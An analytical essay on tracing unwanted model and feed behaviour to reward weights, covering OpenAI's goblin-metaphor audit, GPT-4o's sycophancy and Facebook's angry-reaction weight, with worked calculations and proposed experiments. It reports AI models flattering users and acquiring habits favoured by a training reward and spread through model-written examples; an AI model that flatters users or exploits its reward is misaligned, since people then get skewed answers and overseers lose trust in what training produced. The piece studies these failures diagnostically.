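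The sweep by Han and colleagues is better evidence than anything published about GPT-4o because its three versions differed only in one weight. It still has no real outside measure, since hearts, helpfulness and safety were all training rewards. The count of goodbyes came closest, but it may have been hard to think of before anyone had read the transcripts. As a next step, they suggest a gated reward that counts hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

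### The goblin audit

Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after GPT-5.1 launched.

The first clue came from the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. One of them, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses shared the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so a Nerdy response contained on average

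$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

times as many. This points to the personality but doesn't separate its training from its instructions, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask about goblins more often.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Since the comparison was between outputs for the same task, the higher scores can't be explained by the words turning up more often in easier or more playful tasks.

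OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time. An audit of dozens of rewards could turn up one such result by luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation here because the usage data had already pointed to the same personality.

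### Why a higher score is not yet a cause

The audit is a way of inspecting stored outputs, and it shows which reward favours the habit. How far that reward increases the habit depends on more than the sign of the difference. Let $p$ be the proportion of outputs for a task that mention a goblin, and let $\Delta$ be how much higher those outputs score on the Nerdy reward, on average. The covariance between the mention and the reward is $p(1-p)\Delta$, so the earlier slope formula gives

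$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial w} = \frac{p(1-p)\Delta}{\beta}$$

The 76.2% figure measures how often $\Delta$ was positive, but not the size of $\Delta$, the reward's weight $w$ or the strength of the KL penalty. If every output with a goblin scores exactly 0.05 higher, a weight of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a mention by about 1.65. A difference of 0.005 raises the odds by only 5%. Another reward component might also penalize odd metaphors enough to cancel the bonus.

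Answers that mention goblins may earn reward for their style rather than for the word "goblin" itself. They are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could replace "goblin" with "bug" or "nuisance" in the stored answers, change nothing else, and score them again. If the scores hardly changed, the reward would be favouring the style rather than the word.

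Even that would show only which outputs the reward scores higher. To show that the reward caused the habit, OpenAI would have to train the model with the reward's weight set to zero and find that it mentions goblins less often.

Training itself provides some evidence. The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread to responses without the instructions. It also found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. Models had written some of the material for this kind of training, so a habit encouraged by one reward could reach the next model through its examples.

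This kind of loop can turn a small preference into a large one. If each of four generations multiplied the odds by 1.65 and passed its answers on to the next, the final odds would be about 7.4 times the original odds. The loop also makes a weight test harder to interpret, because a designer who sets the Nerdy weight to zero but keeps the old example answers may still get goblins, and could wrongly conclude that the reward didn't cause them.

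### What happened after OpenAI removed the reward

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring the personality removed its instructions but did not retrain the model. If former Nerdy users started getting ordinary responses, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds even if the model's habits had not changed.

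OpenAI removed the reward from later training and filtered out examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's account has no figures from a model trained after the removal, so it lacks the most important test of the diagnosis.

In the meantime, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction addresses the model's output rather than its training, so goblin counts from Codex with the instruction in place don't show what the model learned.

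Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, even a successor model that never mentioned goblins wouldn't show which change worked. OpenAI could find out by comparing four kinds of training run, with and without the reward, each on filtered and unfiltered examples. It should count mentions of goblins both with and without the Nerdy instructions, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which its investigation also identified as habits. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) varies the instructions this way in a goblin fine-tuning experiment, where the conditions include the Nerdy wording, a plain request to be helpful and no instructions.

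### Facebook and the angry face

Facebook's News Feed predicts how people will respond to posts and uses the predictions to decide what to show, without reinforcement learning. Changing a weight therefore changes the ranking of existing posts immediately. People who write posts then learn which kinds of posts rank highly.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would prioritize "meaningful social interactions". In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz uses internal documents to describe the points Facebook had settled on. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor that depended on how close the people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, and CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*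 give the same values for likes and reactions. The reports disagree about whether replying to an event invitation was worth 15 points or 30.

Facebook chose these numbers in a little over a month, using surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries and experiments on how feedback affected posting. Before launch, it also tested the system at three strengths on a subset of users. As Metz describes them, these tests changed the strength of the scale but didn't check whether "angry" should count for as much as "love".

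By November 2019, a Facebook researcher had found that shares and the "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic political posts. Like the goblin audit, this finding shows what the component correlates with. Facebook then cut the weight from 5 points to 1.5, and later to zero. CBS News dates the first cut to a January 2020 memo and the second to September 2020. Metz cites a September 15 post that planned the second cut for around October 1, so Facebook probably approved it in September.

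The choice of zero was partly about public relations. In July 2020, staff had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook's data scientists found less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence in people's feeds after the company cut the weight to zero, while users were as active as before. This is stronger causal evidence than either OpenAI case provides, because Facebook changed the weight and looked at outcomes that weren't in the formula.

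How much stronger depends on details that Nieman Lab doesn't give, including the size of the effects and whether the data scientists compared random groups of users or compared the feed before and after the changes. The same package of changes also adjusted the weights of other reactions and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments. If the comparison covered the whole package, the change to the angry face's weight may have caused only part of the effects.

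"Angry" reactions also contributed only a small part of the score for some of the posts that people complained about. Hagey and Horwitz mention a divisive BuzzFeed post with 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Suppose the shares had no added text, one comment in ten was significant, the other comments earned nothing, and 5,000 people clicked "angry". Before any adjustments for closeness, the shares would earn 65,000 points, the comments 48,000 and the "angry" reactions 25,000. Setting the weight on "angry" to zero would cut the total by only 18%.

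Facebook had a similar problem when it demoted posts directly. Nieman Lab describes posts with scores as high as a billion, which stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved their scores. A designer who saw no effect from this change would have been wrong to conclude that the score didn't matter.

### What a short test of the feed could miss

Publishers and political parties adapted to the new formula. One Polish party estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. A brief test on a few users can't reveal this kind of adaptation, because a party won't change its social media strategy for a small part of its audience. Such a test is like a training run that stops too early, except that people outside the company are doing the learning.

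The effect of a weight also varied by country. By April 2018, Facebook had found that relying on the new metric reduced the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, it was using a different balance, with more video, in 11 countries.

Other experiments suggest that cutting one weight solved only part of the problem. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook tested a lower weight on the shares and comments it predicted further down a chain of reshares. Using the lower weight for political and health posts reduced false content in early tests, and Facebook adopted it for those topics in spring 2020. But Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if that would materially reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase.

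Facebook also tried adding a component. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a ranking that used light negative feedback, such as clicking the X on a post, to predict what people would dislike. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, compared with a control group. The new component gave people a way to show that they wanted less of something. Setting the weight on "angry" to zero removes a misleading signal but doesn't give people a way to do this.

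Determining what the right weights would have been is harder. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) estimates them from how well each reaction reflects what users value and how noisy the predictions are, and puts most weight on "love" and "wow". Yet CBS News reports that a Facebook researcher had linked "wow", along with "angry" and "haha", to toxic and divisive posts. A weight that looks best for individual users may look bad when judged by its effect on public debate, so the diagnosis can depend on which outside measure is used.

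### Comparing the three cases

| Case | Available comparison | Evidence that the blamed component caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The old model against one with several changes | Weak: the thumbs reward is a plausible suspect, but nobody has published a test of it alone |
| Goblins | Answers to the same task with and without creature words | Moderate: the reward favoured the habit, but there are no results from a model trained without it |
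| Facebook | The feed after the weight on "angry" fell to zero | Fairly strong on direction, though the size is unclear and other weights changed too |

In these cases, the rewards interacted mostly with factors outside the reward formula. GPT-4o's thumbs reward may have had a larger effect because of memory. The goblin reward had some of its effect through training examples, and Facebook's weights had some of theirs through publishers. A sweep that varied only the weights and held everything else at its launch setting could miss all of these effects. Before deciding whether a component caused the problem, a designer should repeat at least the most important comparison with the other recent changes switched off and any recycled training data removed.

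The problem with outside measures was different in each case. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It started counting mentions of goblins because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits. Facebook's surveys had already found in summer 2018 that many users thought their feeds had got worse, but the company took another two years to set the weight on "angry" to zero. A measure helps only if a bad result can stop a launch, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that problems with a model's behaviour could now stop one.

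The fullest record of weights is Facebook's, which became public when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked more than 1,300 documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists the documents that Gizmodo has released, including several on planned changes to the interaction weights and one on using predicted anger to reduce the effect of angry reactions. Outsiders can use these documents to check journalists' accounts. OpenAI explained both of its failures voluntarily and fairly quickly, but it didn't publish the weights, the component scores or the number of datasets, so outsiders can't check its explanations in the same way.

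Companies could publish much more without revealing their formulas. Han and colleagues left the absolute rates of hearts off one graph but reported the relative changes at each weight. OpenAI could do the same for the thumbs reward by defining its launch weight as 1 and reporting the rate of sycophancy at weights of 0, 1/2, 1 and 2.
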